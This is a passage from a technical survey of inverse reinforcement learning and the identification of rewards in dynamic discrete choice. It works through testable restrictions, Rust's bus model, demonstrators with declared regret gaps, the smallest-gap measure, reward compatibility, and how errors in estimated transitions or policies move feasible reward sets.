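Odds of 9, 1 and 3 satisfy this, and imply that the agent prefers $a$ to $b$ and $x$ to $y$. An agent that chooses $a$ with probability 0.9 in environments 1 and 2 and 0.1 in environment 3 has odds of 9, 9 and 1/9, which fail the condition because 81 does not equal 1/81. Unlike the noise-free agent's choices, these can't be explained by indifference.

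### Counting restrictions

In general, $N$ environments supply $Nn(k-1)$ equations for a reward with $nk$ entries. Adding a constant to the whole reward never affects behaviour, so at most $nk - 1$ of these unknowns matter. For a world with 25 states and 4 actions, the size of the grid in the first experiment, the count is:

| What the observer assumes | Equations | Unknowns that matter | Restrictions on behaviour |
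|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, action rewards | 75 | up to 99 | none |
| One environment, state rewards | 75 | up to 24 | at least 51 |
| Two environments, action rewards | 150 | up to 99 | at least 51 |
| Three environments, action rewards | 225 | up to 99 | at least 126 |

Tang uses this count to show that the model becomes testable when the transitions vary and the payoffs do not. The test is the standard one for whether a system of linear equations has a solution. A solution exists if adding the column of observed quantities to the coefficient matrix does not raise its rank.

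Tang's example has three states and two actions. In one environment, the actions move the agent around a ring in opposite directions. In the other, each action can lead to any state, with probability 1/4 or 1/2. There are six equations but only five unknowns that affect them, so the product of the odds over the three states must be the same in both environments, and this is the only restriction.

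The same cancellation as with the traveller explains this. In each state, the reward for one action minus the reward for the other equals $\lambda$ times the log odds, plus a term that depends on the values of the next states. In both of Tang's environments, these terms add up to zero over the three states, so the sum of the log odds depends only on the reward.

Suppose the agent takes the first action with probabilities 1/3, 3/5 and 1/2 in the first environment. The odds of that action are then 1/2, 3/2 and 1, and their product is 3/4. Probabilities of 1/5, 3/8 and 5/6 in the second environment also give a product of 3/4, so some reward explains the agent's behavior in both. If the agent took both actions equally often in every state of the second environment, the product there would be 1, and no reward would explain both behaviors.

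For buses, Tang suggests comparing Zurcher with a manager who has the same costs but runs a route where buses cover different distances from Zurcher's. One of the resulting restrictions can be derived without matrices. If an engine is brand new, replacing it and keeping it lead to the same future, so the odds of replacing it depend only on the immediate costs. Those odds must therefore be equal on both routes.

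The more two environments differ, the more they help identify the reward and the less they help test the model. With two actions and two environments there are $2n$ equations, and if $m$ of them are independent, $2n - m$ restrictions are left for testing. If the environments are identical, $m = n$, so the second adds no information about the reward but imposes $n$ restrictions, which require the agent to behave the same way in both. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, show that environments drawn at random from continuous distributions almost surely reach the maximum, $m = 2n - 1$. The reward is then known up to a constant, and one restriction remains. The maximum cannot be reached if one action works identically in both environments and the other does too in at least two states.

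They point to ordinary data with this structure. People with private and public pensions face different future incomes, but may well value income and leisure in the same way. The weak point is the assumption that they do, because a failed test shows only that no single reward fits both groups under the assumed noise, and the groups may want different things.

### Two agents with different patience

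Changing the discount factor can help identify the reward, just as changing the transitions can. Cao and colleagues consider two noisy agents that share a reward but differ in their discount factors or their transitions. They call such a pair value-distinguishing if two value functions can imply the same reward only when at least one of them is constant. They prove that, for a value-distinguishing pair, the reward that explains both agents is unique up to a constant, if one exists.

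The two-state world, with $\lambda = 1$, shows both outcomes. The agent from the earlier table has $\gamma = 0.9$, and its odds of switching are 1/9 in state 1 and 4 in state 2. In state 1, the reward for switching minus the reward for staying equals the log odds of switching plus $\gamma(V(1) - V(2))$. In state 2, the value term has the opposite sign, so adding the two reward differences cancels the value terms and leaves the log of the product of the odds. That product is therefore 4/9 for every agent with this reward, whatever its discount factor.

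Suppose a less patient agent, with $\gamma = 0.5$, switches 40% of the time in both states. Its odds are 2/3 in each, and the product is 4/9 as required. Up to a constant, the only reward that explains both agents is:

| | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1.92 | 3.43 |
| State 2 | 0 | −2.32 |

State 1 is the better state to be in, but leaving it brings a bonus and returning to it brings a penalty. The patient agent usually forgoes the bonus and accepts the penalty to return, while the impatient agent does so less often. If the impatient agent had switched half the time in both states, the product of its odds would have been 1, and no single reward could have explained both policies.

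Cao and colleagues warn that the answer may be unstable when the equations are close to dependent. In this example, computing $V(1) - V(2)$ requires dividing by a number proportional to the gap between the discount factors. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, small errors in the observed frequencies would cause large errors in the reward.

### News that affects only the future

When there is only one environment and the discount factor is unknown, economists look for something that changes an agent's prospects without changing its current reward. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give examples such as the expected quality of future releases for a games console and the resale price of a textbook. The assumption that two states have the same immediate reward for some action is called an exclusion restriction.

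In one example, subscribers choose each month whether to renew or quit for good. Quitting is worth 0, and $\lambda = 1$. The formula for the choice probabilities then gives $V = -\log \pi(\text{quit})$, so we can calculate how much a subscription is worth at that point from the share of subscribers who quit that month. All subscribers get the same programme this month, but some hear that next month's will be good and others that it will be poor.

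When the next month comes, 20% quit if the programme is good and 50% if it is poor. The two values are $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that this month two thirds of those who expect a good programme renew, and half of those who expect a poor one. The odds are 2 and 1. The current reward cancels from the comparison, and

$$\log 2 - \log 1 = \gamma\,(1.61 - 0.69),$$

so $\gamma$ is about 0.76. If three quarters of the optimistic group had renewed, $\gamma$ would have to be 1.2. If fewer than half had, it would have to be negative. Neither is allowed, so such data would refute the model.

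Abbring and Daljord show that exclusion restrictions have this kind of testable content in general. They also show that, contrary to a common belief, the equation for $\gamma$ is not linear and may have several solutions, except in special cases such as this one, where an action ends the problem. The number of solutions is finite if we exclude values very close to 1. Magnac and Thesmar earlier proposed a restriction that gives a linear equation, but it applies to a mixture of current rewards and later values that is hard to judge in practice. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) requires at least two exclusion restrictions for agents who give extra weight to the present and so have two unknown discount parameters.

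### Zurcher's buses without a known noise distribution

All these equations assume that the distribution of the shocks is known, but nobody has observed Zurcher's. Norets and Tang drop that assumption and require only that the shocks have mean zero, have a positive density, and do not depend on the mileage. The conditions then become linear inequalities again. At each mileage there is a cut-off, and Zurcher replaces the engine when the shock falls on one side of it. The cut-offs are unknown, but the observed probabilities determine how much of the distribution lies between them. A suitable distribution exists exactly when the average shock between each pair of neighbouring cut-offs lies between those cut-offs, with similar conditions at the two ends. A linear program can check whether any reward fits.

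In their version of Rust's model, mileage falls into 90 intervals. Replacing has a reward of 0, and keeping the engine in interval $k$ has a reward of $\theta_0 + \theta_1 k$, with $\theta_1$ negative because old engines cost more to maintain. Most of their results come from simulated data with $\theta_0 = 5.07$, $\theta_1 = -0.0023$ and a discount factor of 0.999. Even when the choice probabilities are known perfectly, they are consistent with values of $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ that differ from the true ones by a factor of five. Without the assumption that the reward falls linearly, some feasible rewards are more than a thousand times too large.

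The straight line restricts the discount factor only when combined with assumptions about the noise. If the shocks can have any distribution, then for every discount factor between 0 and 1, some $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ fit. If their distribution must stay close to the one Rust assumed, the feasible set is empty for discount factors below 0.52.

Norets and Tang took their real data from one group of buses in Rust's records. Rust's estimates for this group were 10.075 for $\theta_0$ (standard error 1.582) and $-0.002293$ for $\theta_1$ (standard error 0.000639). Norets and Tang computed a 90% confidence set without Rust's assumption about the shocks, and concluded from the comparison that such assumptions can have an enormous effect on the estimates.

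Predictions about behaviour are much less affected. One such prediction, for the simulated fleet, is what Zurcher would do if the buses covered less ground, so that a bus stayed in the same mileage interval 60% of the time instead of 39%. For engines below interval 85, the possible replacement probabilities lie in a narrow range, even though the rewards behind them vary widely. For a new engine, the probability does not change at all, for the same reason that it has to agree between two routes.

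## Imperfect demonstrators: how far a policy is from being explained

People rarely demonstrate a task optimally, or with the precise kind of noise the last section assumed. A single mistake can leave an otherwise sensible policy with no explanation except indifference. Ng and Russell's penalized program still returned a reward in such cases, but its output did not show how badly the reward fitted. Another approach is to decide in advance how far below the optimum a demonstrator may fall, and keep every reward under which the demonstrator stays within that limit.

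### Optimality as two linear programs that meet

If we multiply the discounted frequencies in a policy's occupancy measure $d(s,a)$ by $1-\gamma$, they sum to 1, and the return $r \cdot d$ becomes an average reward per step. All returns in this section are on that scale. (At $\gamma = 0.9$, multiply by 10 to get back to the totals of the earlier sections.)

A set of non-negative frequencies belongs to some policy exactly when it balances in every state $s'$:

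$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P_a(s,s')\,d(s,a),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The left-hand side is the time the agent spends in $s'$, and the right-hand side adds up the ways of getting there, by starting there or by arriving from elsewhere. These equations are linear, so the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Finding the best policy for a known reward means maximizing $r \cdot d$ over this polytope, which is a linear program.

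Every linear program has a dual. Here the dual looks for numbers $v(s)$ that minimize $(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)v(s)$ subject to

$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')\,v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

Any such $v$ is an upper bound on what a policy can earn. Whatever the agent does in $s$, its reward plus the discounted $v$ of the next state is at most $v(s)$, and repeating this step by step bounds the whole return. The lowest bound equals the best achievable return. A demonstrator with occupancy measure $d_e$ is therefore optimal under $r$ exactly when some $v$ satisfies the inequalities and

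$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)v(s) = r \cdot d_e.$$

When the reward is unknown, every condition is jointly linear in the unknowns $r$ and $v$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* builds on this form, which requires no matrix inverse and depends on the demonstrator's policy only through $d_e$.

The slack in each inequality, $L(s,a) = v(s) - r(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P_a(s,s')v(s')$, is the loss from the formula for feasible action rewards. If we multiply the balance equations by $v$ and add them up, we get

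$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)v(s) - r\cdot d = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,L(s,a)$$

for every achievable $d$. When $v$ is the optimal value function, the left-hand side is the agent's regret, the best achievable return minus its own. So regret is the average loss over the things the agent actually does.

In the two-state world, let the agent start in state 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards that depend only on the state. Only the share of time in state 1 matters, and it ranges from 0.1 (leave at once and never return) to 1, so the polytope is a line segment. "Always to 1" sits at one end and is optimal for every reward in the half-plane $r(1) \ge r(2)$. "Always switch" has a share of about 0.53, which is inside the segment. If the two states have different rewards, one of the ends is better than this policy, so only constant rewards make it optimal. These sets of rewards are examples of the normal cone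 from the first section. In higher dimensions too, policies at the corners of the polytope have wide cones of feasible rewards, while policies inside it have only the trivial rewards.

"Always stay" is also at an end of the segment, because an agent that starts in state 1 and stays there never visits state 2. Only constant rewards satisfy the inequalities for this policy at every state, but when the agent starts in state 1, any reward that is higher in state 1 than in state 2 also explains it.

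### A declared gap

To tolerate mistakes, replace the equality by

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)v(s) - r \cdot d_e \le \varepsilon.$$

This admits every reward under which the demonstrator's regret is at most $\varepsilon$. For "always switch", the regret is 0.474 for each unit by which $r(1)$ exceeds $r(2)$, and 0.426 for each unit by which $r(2)$ exceeds $r(1)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the set of admitted rewards therefore widens from the line of constant rewards to the strip where $-0.235 \le r(1) - r(2) \le 0.211$.

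A strip is no longer a cone. Dividing any reward by a large enough number brings it into the strip, because the agent's loss shrinks with the reward. A declared gap is therefore meaningful only when the scale of the rewards is fixed, which is why *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1.

Several demonstrators can each have their own gap. The feasible set is then the intersection of their individual feasible sets. The same $v$ can be used for all of them because the best achievable return depends on the reward, not the demonstrator.

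### Amateurs beside an expert

A racing team can watch its professionals, its test drivers and its juniors. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, study what the weaker drivers add when one expert is known to be optimal. For each of the others, the observer knows a number $\xi$, the most by which that driver's value falls short of the expert's in any state. (These are ordinary discounted totals, not averages.)

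The expert alone gives the familiar formula, in which the losses of unplayed actions can be any non-negative numbers. Each amateur then adds linear constraints: from every starting state, the amateur's discounted total of losses must be at most $\xi$. If both drivers always take one action per state, the loss of any action the amateur takes is itself at most $\xi$. (In the paper's state-by-state version of the constraint, the inner sum runs over actions the amateur never plays, which would make it zero. It should run over actions the expert never plays.)

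In the paper's example, the expert and the amateur choose different actions in one state and behave identically afterwards. The expert's choice implies that $r(A_1) \ge r(A_2)$. The amateur's choice adds the constraint $r(A_1) - r(A_2) \le \xi$, which is informative if $\xi$ is below 1, since rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This helps with a problem from the section on action rewards, that an expert's choice doesn't show how much worse the alternatives are. An amateur who acts differently and does nearly as well puts an upper limit on that difference. An amateur who copies the expert, or whose $\xi$ is as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, adds no information. The observer also needs extra data to estimate the amateurs' policies.

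But upper limits on losses always allow a loss of zero, so the trivial rewards remain feasible however many amateurs the observer adds. A very good amateur with very different habits pushes the feasible set towards those rewards.

### Demonstrators who all make mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* studies the case where an optimal policy exists but nobody demonstrates it. The observer sees only imperfect demonstrators and their declared gaps, and wants to find the rewards that would make the unseen policy optimal. The theory assumes that the data are consistent, meaning that the declared gaps are large enough not to exclude any of the target rewards.

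Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set, and it does so exactly when the newcomer's declared gap is smaller than their regret under some reward still in the set. There is also a simpler test that is sufficient but not necessary. Let $Z$ be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators have visited, and let $\alpha$ be the share of time the newcomer spends outside it. The set shrinks if

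$$\varepsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}.$$

The proof uses a reward of $1/|Z|$ on every pair in $Z$ and zero elsewhere. All earlier demonstrators attain the maximum return under this reward, so it was feasible before the new demonstrator was added. The new demonstrator falls short of the maximum by $\alpha/|Z|$, which exceeds the declared gap.

Two theorems bound how wrong a surviving reward can be, measured by the regret of the unseen optimal policy under that reward. The first theorem's bound is the distance from the optimal policy's occupancy measure to some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, plus the same mixture of their gaps. Suppose that, in a one-state problem, the demonstrator picks the right action 90% of the time and has a declared gap of 0.1. Rewards under which the wrong action is better by up to 0.11 survive, because the demonstrator's regret under them is at most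 $0.9 \times 0.11$, which is within the gap. The optimal policy's regret can therefore reach 0.11, well below the theorem's bound of $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$.

The second theorem does not require anyone to be close to optimal. Take a bad reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal policy has a regret above $\delta$. Suppose there is a good reward $r'$ and a demonstrator $k$ such that

- under $r'$, demonstrator $k$'s regret is within $\delta$ of the declared gap $\varepsilon_k$, and
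- the optimal policy's lead over $k$ is larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

Demonstrator $k$'s regret under $\tilde r$ is the optimal policy's regret plus that policy's lead over $k$. The first is more than $\delta$ and the second is more than $\varepsilon_k - \delta$, so the total exceeds $\varepsilon_k$ and the data exclude $\tilde r$. If the data exclude every bad reward this way, the optimal policy's regret is at most $\delta$ under every remaining reward. A finite number of demonstrators is enough. But the declared gaps must be nearly exact, and an observer who declares twice the true gap may lose the guarantee.

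Both theorems are limited because the normalized set includes the constant reward, under which every policy has zero regret. Mixing a fraction $t$ of any other normalized reward with a fraction $1-t$ of the constant one multiplies every regret by $t$. Since no regret exceeds 1, the mixture satisfies every demonstrator's constraint when $t$ is the smallest declared gap. With gaps of 0.1, for example, the constraints allow a mixture containing one-tenth of any normalized reward, even one that makes the optimal policy the worst available. The paper's conclusion refers to exact recovery under sufficient coverage, but by this argument exact recovery requires a declared gap of zero, and therefore an optimal demonstrator.

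### Portals and arithmetic tools

The first experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden portals. The agent starts in a random square and can move in four directions or use a portal if it is standing at an entrance. In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second knows two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knows all 20. In the other version, each demonstrator knows a single, different portal. Every declared gap was 0.1.

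The comparison method was maximum likelihood under a noisy-choice model like those of the last section, with one reward shared by all demonstrators. The scores are the optimal policy's regret under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge | Maximum likelihood | 0.594 | 0.330 |
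| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum likelihood | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The likelihood method does badly for a reason the paper isolates in a one-state example. One good demonstrator nearly always picks the right action, and many bad ones always pick the wrong one. The likelihood counts choices, so enough bad demonstrators outvote the good one. In the feasible set they can't, because a bad demonstrator with a large declared gap adds a constraint that excludes nothing. (A similar example defeats methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations.)

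The theorems' bounds apply to the worst reward in the feasible set, while the experiment scores one reward from the set, chosen to maximize the average demonstrator's lead over a baseline policy. Some of the feasible-set method's success may therefore come from this selection rule, which the likelihood method doesn't have. The simple shrinkage test doesn't help either, because with random starting squares one demonstrator already visits about 400 state-action pairs, so the test would require a declared gap below 0.0025.

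In the second experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Five demonstrators knew one tool each and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. As with the mountain car, the problem was too large for hard constraints, so penalties replaced them. The test was how often the trained model scored the correct answer above one with a wrong tool name. The rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with all five, while the likelihood method averaged 0.323. (The text gives a constant score a rate of 0.5, but the formula counts only strict wins, so a constant would get 0. The fair comparison is with random guessing.)

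This design suits the selection rule unusually well because the baseline answer had "unknown" in place of every tool, so the demonstrators differed from it only where they were right.

### Why contradictory demonstrators go unnoticed

Suppose two demonstrators in the two-state world both start in state 1, but one always heads for state 1 and the other always heads for state 2. They plainly want different things. If each has a declared gap of 0.1, the state rewards that satisfy both are those with $|r(1) - r(2)| \le 0.11$, so the feasible set is not empty and the program does not detect the conflict.

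The consistency assumption, that some target reward fits every demonstrator, rules out such data in advance. But an observer can't test this assumption by checking whether the set of feasible rewards is empty, because the constant reward satisfies every demonstrator even when the assumption is false. To detect a contradiction, the observer first has to exclude constant and nearly constant rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* treats these rewards as an ambiguity to reduce and offers three remedies, which differ considerably in how well they would serve as a test.

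The first is the selection rule from the experiments. It picks the reward that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a baseline, such as an agent that acts at random. The paper notes that this avoids rewards under which the two do equally well. But when all gaps are positive, the feasible set contains a diluted version of every reward, so if the average demonstrator differs from the baseline at all, some feasible reward puts it ahead. With a second copy of the demonstrator who heads for state 1, the rule returns a slight preference for state 1, even though the demonstrators still conflict.

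The second remedy penalises untried behaviour by requiring a slack of at least $\delta$ for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits. Whether this rules out the constant reward depends on $\delta$. If $\delta$ is no larger than the smallest declared gap, we can raise $v$ equally in all states until every slack equals $\delta$. The constant reward then remains feasible, because the added slack stays within each demonstrator's declared gap.

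The third remedy does work as a test. It uses outside knowledge that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a stated margin:

$$r \cdot (d_i - d_j) \ge \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

No constant reward can satisfy this if the margin is positive. Margins also add up along a chain. If Ann beats Bob by 0.1 and Bob beats Carl by 0.2, the best and worst returns must differ by at least 0.3. The set of rewards that fit can now be empty. If we know that the first of our two demonstrators beats the second by 0.2, no reward fits, because the second must be within 0.1 of the best. No reward fits if Carl also beats Ann either, because the returns cancel when we add the comparisons around the circle, as in the traveller's circle with fares.

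### The smallest gap

Declared gaps are often guesses. When the gaps are unknown, the paper suggests starting with mild values and tightening them while monitoring validation results and constraint violations. Tightening never makes the exact program infeasible, because a constant reward satisfies the constraints however small the gaps are. If we require the reward to vary by a fixed amount, tightening eventually makes the program infeasible, and the gap at which this happens measures how far the policy is from being explained.

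For state rewards, define the smallest gap of a policy with occupancy measure $d_e$ as

$$\varepsilon^* = \min_{r}\Bigl(\max_d r\cdot d - r \cdot d_e\Bigr) \quad \text{over rewards with } \max_s r(s) - \min_s r(s) = 1.$$

Take "always switch" from state 1. The agent spends a share $1/(1+\gamma)$ of its time in state 1 and $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ in state 2. Adding a constant changes nothing, so only two rewards need checking. Under $(1,0)$ the best policy stays put and earns 1, which leaves a regret of

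$$1 - \frac{1}{1+\gamma} = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}.$$

Under $(0,1)$ the best policy switches once and then stays, for a return of $\gamma$, and the regret is

$$\gamma - \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma} = \frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma}.$$

The second is smaller. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is about 0.43, so even under the most favourable non-constant reward, the agent gives up 0.43 per step out of a best possible 0.9.

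In larger worlds, fix one state's reward at 1 and another's at 0, keep the rest in between, and minimize the regret with the dual form above. Doing this for every ordered pair of states takes $n(n-1)$ linear programs. Several policies from earlier sections that only constants could explain turn out to be very different distances from an explanation (all with $\gamma = 0.9$):

| Policy | Starts in | Closest reward | Smallest gap |
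|---|---|---|---|
| Always switch, two states | State 1 | 1 in state 2 only | 0.43 |
| Circle through three cities, with the option to stay | San Francisco | 0 in San Francisco, 1 elsewhere | 0.27 |
| Stay in the middle of a three-position track, reward proportional to position | Position 1 | Rising or falling | 0.45 |
| Walk to 3 and stop, on a track from 0 to 4, reward proportional to position | Position 0 | Rising | 0.16 |

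Ng and Russell's penalty separated the cases in the last two rows, returning zero reward for the short track and a rising reward for the long one. The gap of 0.16 adds what the penalized program left out, which is how far the policy falls short of optimal if we assume the agent likes to be far to the right.

A small gap means that some reward fits nearly as well as optimality would require, but that reward may not be a believable motive. In the traveller's row, the closest explanation of the circle is a dislike of San Francisco, a city the traveller returns to every third step. On a ring of ten cities, a dislike of the starting city alone would leave a gap of only about 0.05, because the traveller is rarely there.

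The smallest gap also depends on the chosen starting distribution and discount factor. For "always stay", it is 0 if the agent starts in state 1, but 0.45 if the agent is equally likely to start in either state. For "always switch" from state 1, it falls to about 0.0001 when the discount factor is 0.01, because almost all of the return comes from the first step, before the agent has acted.

Fixing the range of the rewards excludes constant rewards but not every trivial one. Suppose the agent starts at an entrance that it leaves at once, whatever it does, and never sees again. A reward of 1 for being there and 0 elsewhere has a range of 1 but gives every policy a gap of 0. A safer rule fixes the difference between the best and the worst return at 1. "Always switch" then has a smallest gap of $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, or 0.47, so even under the reward that favors it most, its return is nearly half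 of the way from the best to the worst.

With action rewards, this safer rule is necessary because shaped versions of the zero reward can have any range. Every fixed policy then has a smallest gap of 0, because the indicator reward makes it optimal. The measure can also distinguish between mixed policies that have the same feasible set. For example, a traveller who moves on 99% of the time and one who decides by tossing a coin have the same feasible rewards, but under a reward of 1 for moving on and 0 for staying, their regrets are 0.01 and 0.5 respectively.

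### Grading rewards

The smallest gap grades a policy. *Reward Compatibility* uses the same regret to grade rewards. For a given expert, each reward gets the score

$$\bar{C}(r) = \text{best achievable return} - \text{the expert's return}.$$

The feasible set consists of the rewards that score 0, and rewards outside it now differ in how wrong they are. In the paper's example, an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup scores 0.01. A reward of 1 for the cake and 0 for the other two scores 1. The feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right. Swapping the values of the cake and the soup in the first reward leaves its score at 0.01, as it should, because the expert's choice gives no evidence about which of the two is better.

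One reason for the change is that the exact feasible set can depend on a single state. Suppose an agent starts in one of $S$ states, acts once, and the only feature is whether it takes action $a$, so that the reward is $\theta$ for $a$ and 0 otherwise. If the expert takes $a$ in every state, any $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is feasible, but if it takes another action in just one state, only $\theta = 0$ is. An observer who has missed even one state can't know which set is correct, and in a large world some state will always be missing. The score barely changes, however. If the starting states are equally likely, one departure from $a$ lowers the expected reward by $\theta/S$, which is 0.001 for a thousand states and $\theta = 1$.

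The other, practical reason is that the feasible set usually contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them. *Reward Compatibility* turns the task into a classification problem. Given a proposed reward, the algorithm estimates its score and accepts the reward if the score is below a threshold $\Delta$. This suits an engineer who has already written down a reward and wants to know whether it matches the expert's behavior.

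But the accepted set is then larger than the feasible set, and the observer has to choose how much larger. If the estimated scores are accurate to within $\epsilon$, rewards that score within $\epsilon$ of the threshold may be wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

The scores also depend on the reward's scale. The paper limits rewards to between $-1$ and 1, but they can still be arbitrarily small. If we divide the bad muffin reward by 100, it gives 0.01 for the cake and nothing for the rest. Its score is now 0.01, the same as the nearly right reward's, although it still describes an expert who cares only about cake. The zero reward scores 0, the best possible score. Dividing each score by the difference between the best and worst returns fixes this for non-trivial rewards. The two muffin rewards then score 0.01 and 1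 at any scale, and a threshold below the policy's smallest gap on this scale rejects every non-trivial reward.

For experts who are known to be imperfect, the paper lets the observer declare a range $[L, U]$ for the regret, and scores a reward by how far the expert's regret under it lies outside the range. A positive lower limit, unlike an upper limit, rules out trivial rewards. An expert who falls short by at least $L$ can't be indifferent, so every trivial reward gets a score of $L$ instead of 0. The feasible set can now be empty without any further condition. It can also fall into separate pieces, so a single linear program can no longer search it. In the one-feature example, a moderately positive $\theta$ and a moderately negative one may both produce the right amount of regret while the values between them produce too little.

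## A policy known only from recorded data

So far the observer has known the whole policy and all the transition probabilities. In practice, the observer has to estimate both from records of which action the agent took in a state and which state followed. The recorded actions determine which inequalities apply and which of them become equalities, while the recorded outcomes determine the coefficients. An error in the estimated transition probabilities therefore changes the angle of the boundaries that the inequalities define.

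A state that never appears in the records should impose no inequality, since nobody knows what the agent would do there. Software still needs something to fill the gap. In their 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues estimate that the expert takes all actions equally often in a state without samples. Read literally, this default makes all actions there tie, which is the strongest constraint a state can impose. If the two-state agent starts in state 1 and never leaves it, the default would tie the two actions in state 2, and only constant state rewards would remain. (The default does no harm in the paper, because the algorithm samples every state before it stops.)

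### One stray record

Suppose we have 1,000 records of the two-state agent, 500 from each state. In 999 of them the agent follows "always to 1", and in the other it switches in state 1.

An optimal agent takes two different actions in one state only if they tie, so the stray record forces $V(1) = V(2)$, even though the records as a whole clearly suggest that the agent prefers state 1. With state rewards, the feasible set shrinks from the half-plane $r(1) \ge r(2)$ to the line of constants. The lopsided frequencies don't change this, just as the bias in the traveller's coin made no difference. The noisy-choice model can't match the raw frequencies either, because the agent never stayed in state 2 and no finite reward gives an action probability zero.

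The stray record may reflect a mistake by the agent or an error in recording the action. A declared gap, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allows for either. Suppose the agent switches in state 1 with probability 1/500 and always switches back from state 2. If it starts in state 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it spends 99.82% of its discounted time there, so its regret under the reward $(1, 0)$ is only 0.0018 per step. With a declared gap of 0.01, the admitted rewards can favour state 1 by up to 5.6 but state 2 by no more than 0.011. This recovers nearly everything lost because of the stray record, but the observer had to choose the gap.

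With action rewards, a penalty for staying in state 2 would still be a non-trivial explanation, as before.

### How far apart two feasible sets are

Metelli and colleagues measure the effect of an error by the Hausdorff distance between the true feasible set and the estimated one. They restrict rewards to between $-1$ and 1 and define the distance between two rewards as the largest absolute difference between corresponding entries. The Hausdorff distance is then the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other.

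In the stray-record example, the half-plane contains the reward $(1, -1)$, and the nearest constant reward is $(0, 0)$, at distance 1. The half-plane also contains every constant reward, so the distance in the other direction is 0 and the distance between the sets is 1. No two feasible sets can be further apart, because both contain the zero reward, which is within 1 of every allowed reward. A single record in a thousand has therefore changed the feasible set by the largest possible distance.

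By this measure action rewards fare no better. A reward of 1 for staying in state 1 and $-1$ for everything else makes "always to 1" optimal. For the two actions in state 1 to tie at $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward must satisfy

$$1.9\,r(1,\text{stay}) = r(1,\text{switch}) + 0.9\,r(2,\text{switch}).$$

The left-hand side is now 1.9 and the right-hand side is $-1.9$. To make them equal, at least one of the three rewards has to change by 1 or more.

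For problems with $H$ steps, no discounting, and rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the step, the paper proves that the distance between two feasible sets is at most

$$\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much the two inverse problems differ. It is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of the number of steps left times the sum of two terms. The first term is 1 if only one of the two policies ever plays the action in that state at that step, and 0 otherwise. The second is the total absolute difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities.

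This formula depends on the policies only through the set of actions they play. Estimating a frequency as 60% when it is really 50% therefore does not change the result, since both frequencies imply the same tie. But estimating 0 when the true frequency is 0.1% gives the wrong set of inequalities. Then $\rho$ is at least 1, so the bound is also at least 1 and guarantees nothing.

### Errors in the transitions

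The bound also shows that when action rewards are allowed, small errors in the transition probabilities move the feasible set only a little. This is not guaranteed for state rewards. In an example from the same paper, an agent at a fork chooses action $a$ over action $b$. Action $b$ leads to place $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, while action $a$ is slightly more likely to lead to $x$.

Say that the probability is 0.51. The agent's choice then implies $r(x) \ge r(y)$. If the observer estimates 0.49 instead, the same choice implies $r(x) \le r(y)$. The two feasible sets have only the ties in common, and the distance between them is 1, however close to one half the two probabilities are. (The main text prints the second inequality the wrong way round, but the appendix derives it correctly.)

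This kind of mistake is easy to make. Even if the observer knows that $b$ is fair, 100 trials of $a$ give an estimate below one half about 38% of the time. After 10,000 trials the chance is still about 2%.

With action rewards, the same mistake requires only a small correction. Suppose $x$ is worth 1, $y$ is worth $-1$, and the actions themselves have zero reward. Under the wrong estimate, $a$ seems to be worth 0.02 less than $b$. Raising the reward for $a$ by 0.01 and lowering the reward for $b$ by 0.01 makes the agent's choice optimal again, so the nearest feasible reward is 0.01 away.

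Metelli and colleagues show that two other common restrictions also remove this protection. If the reward must be the same at every step, an arbitrarily small error can shift the set of feasible rewards by at least 1/4. If the observed action must be better than every alternative by a fixed margin, an error can leave no feasible reward.

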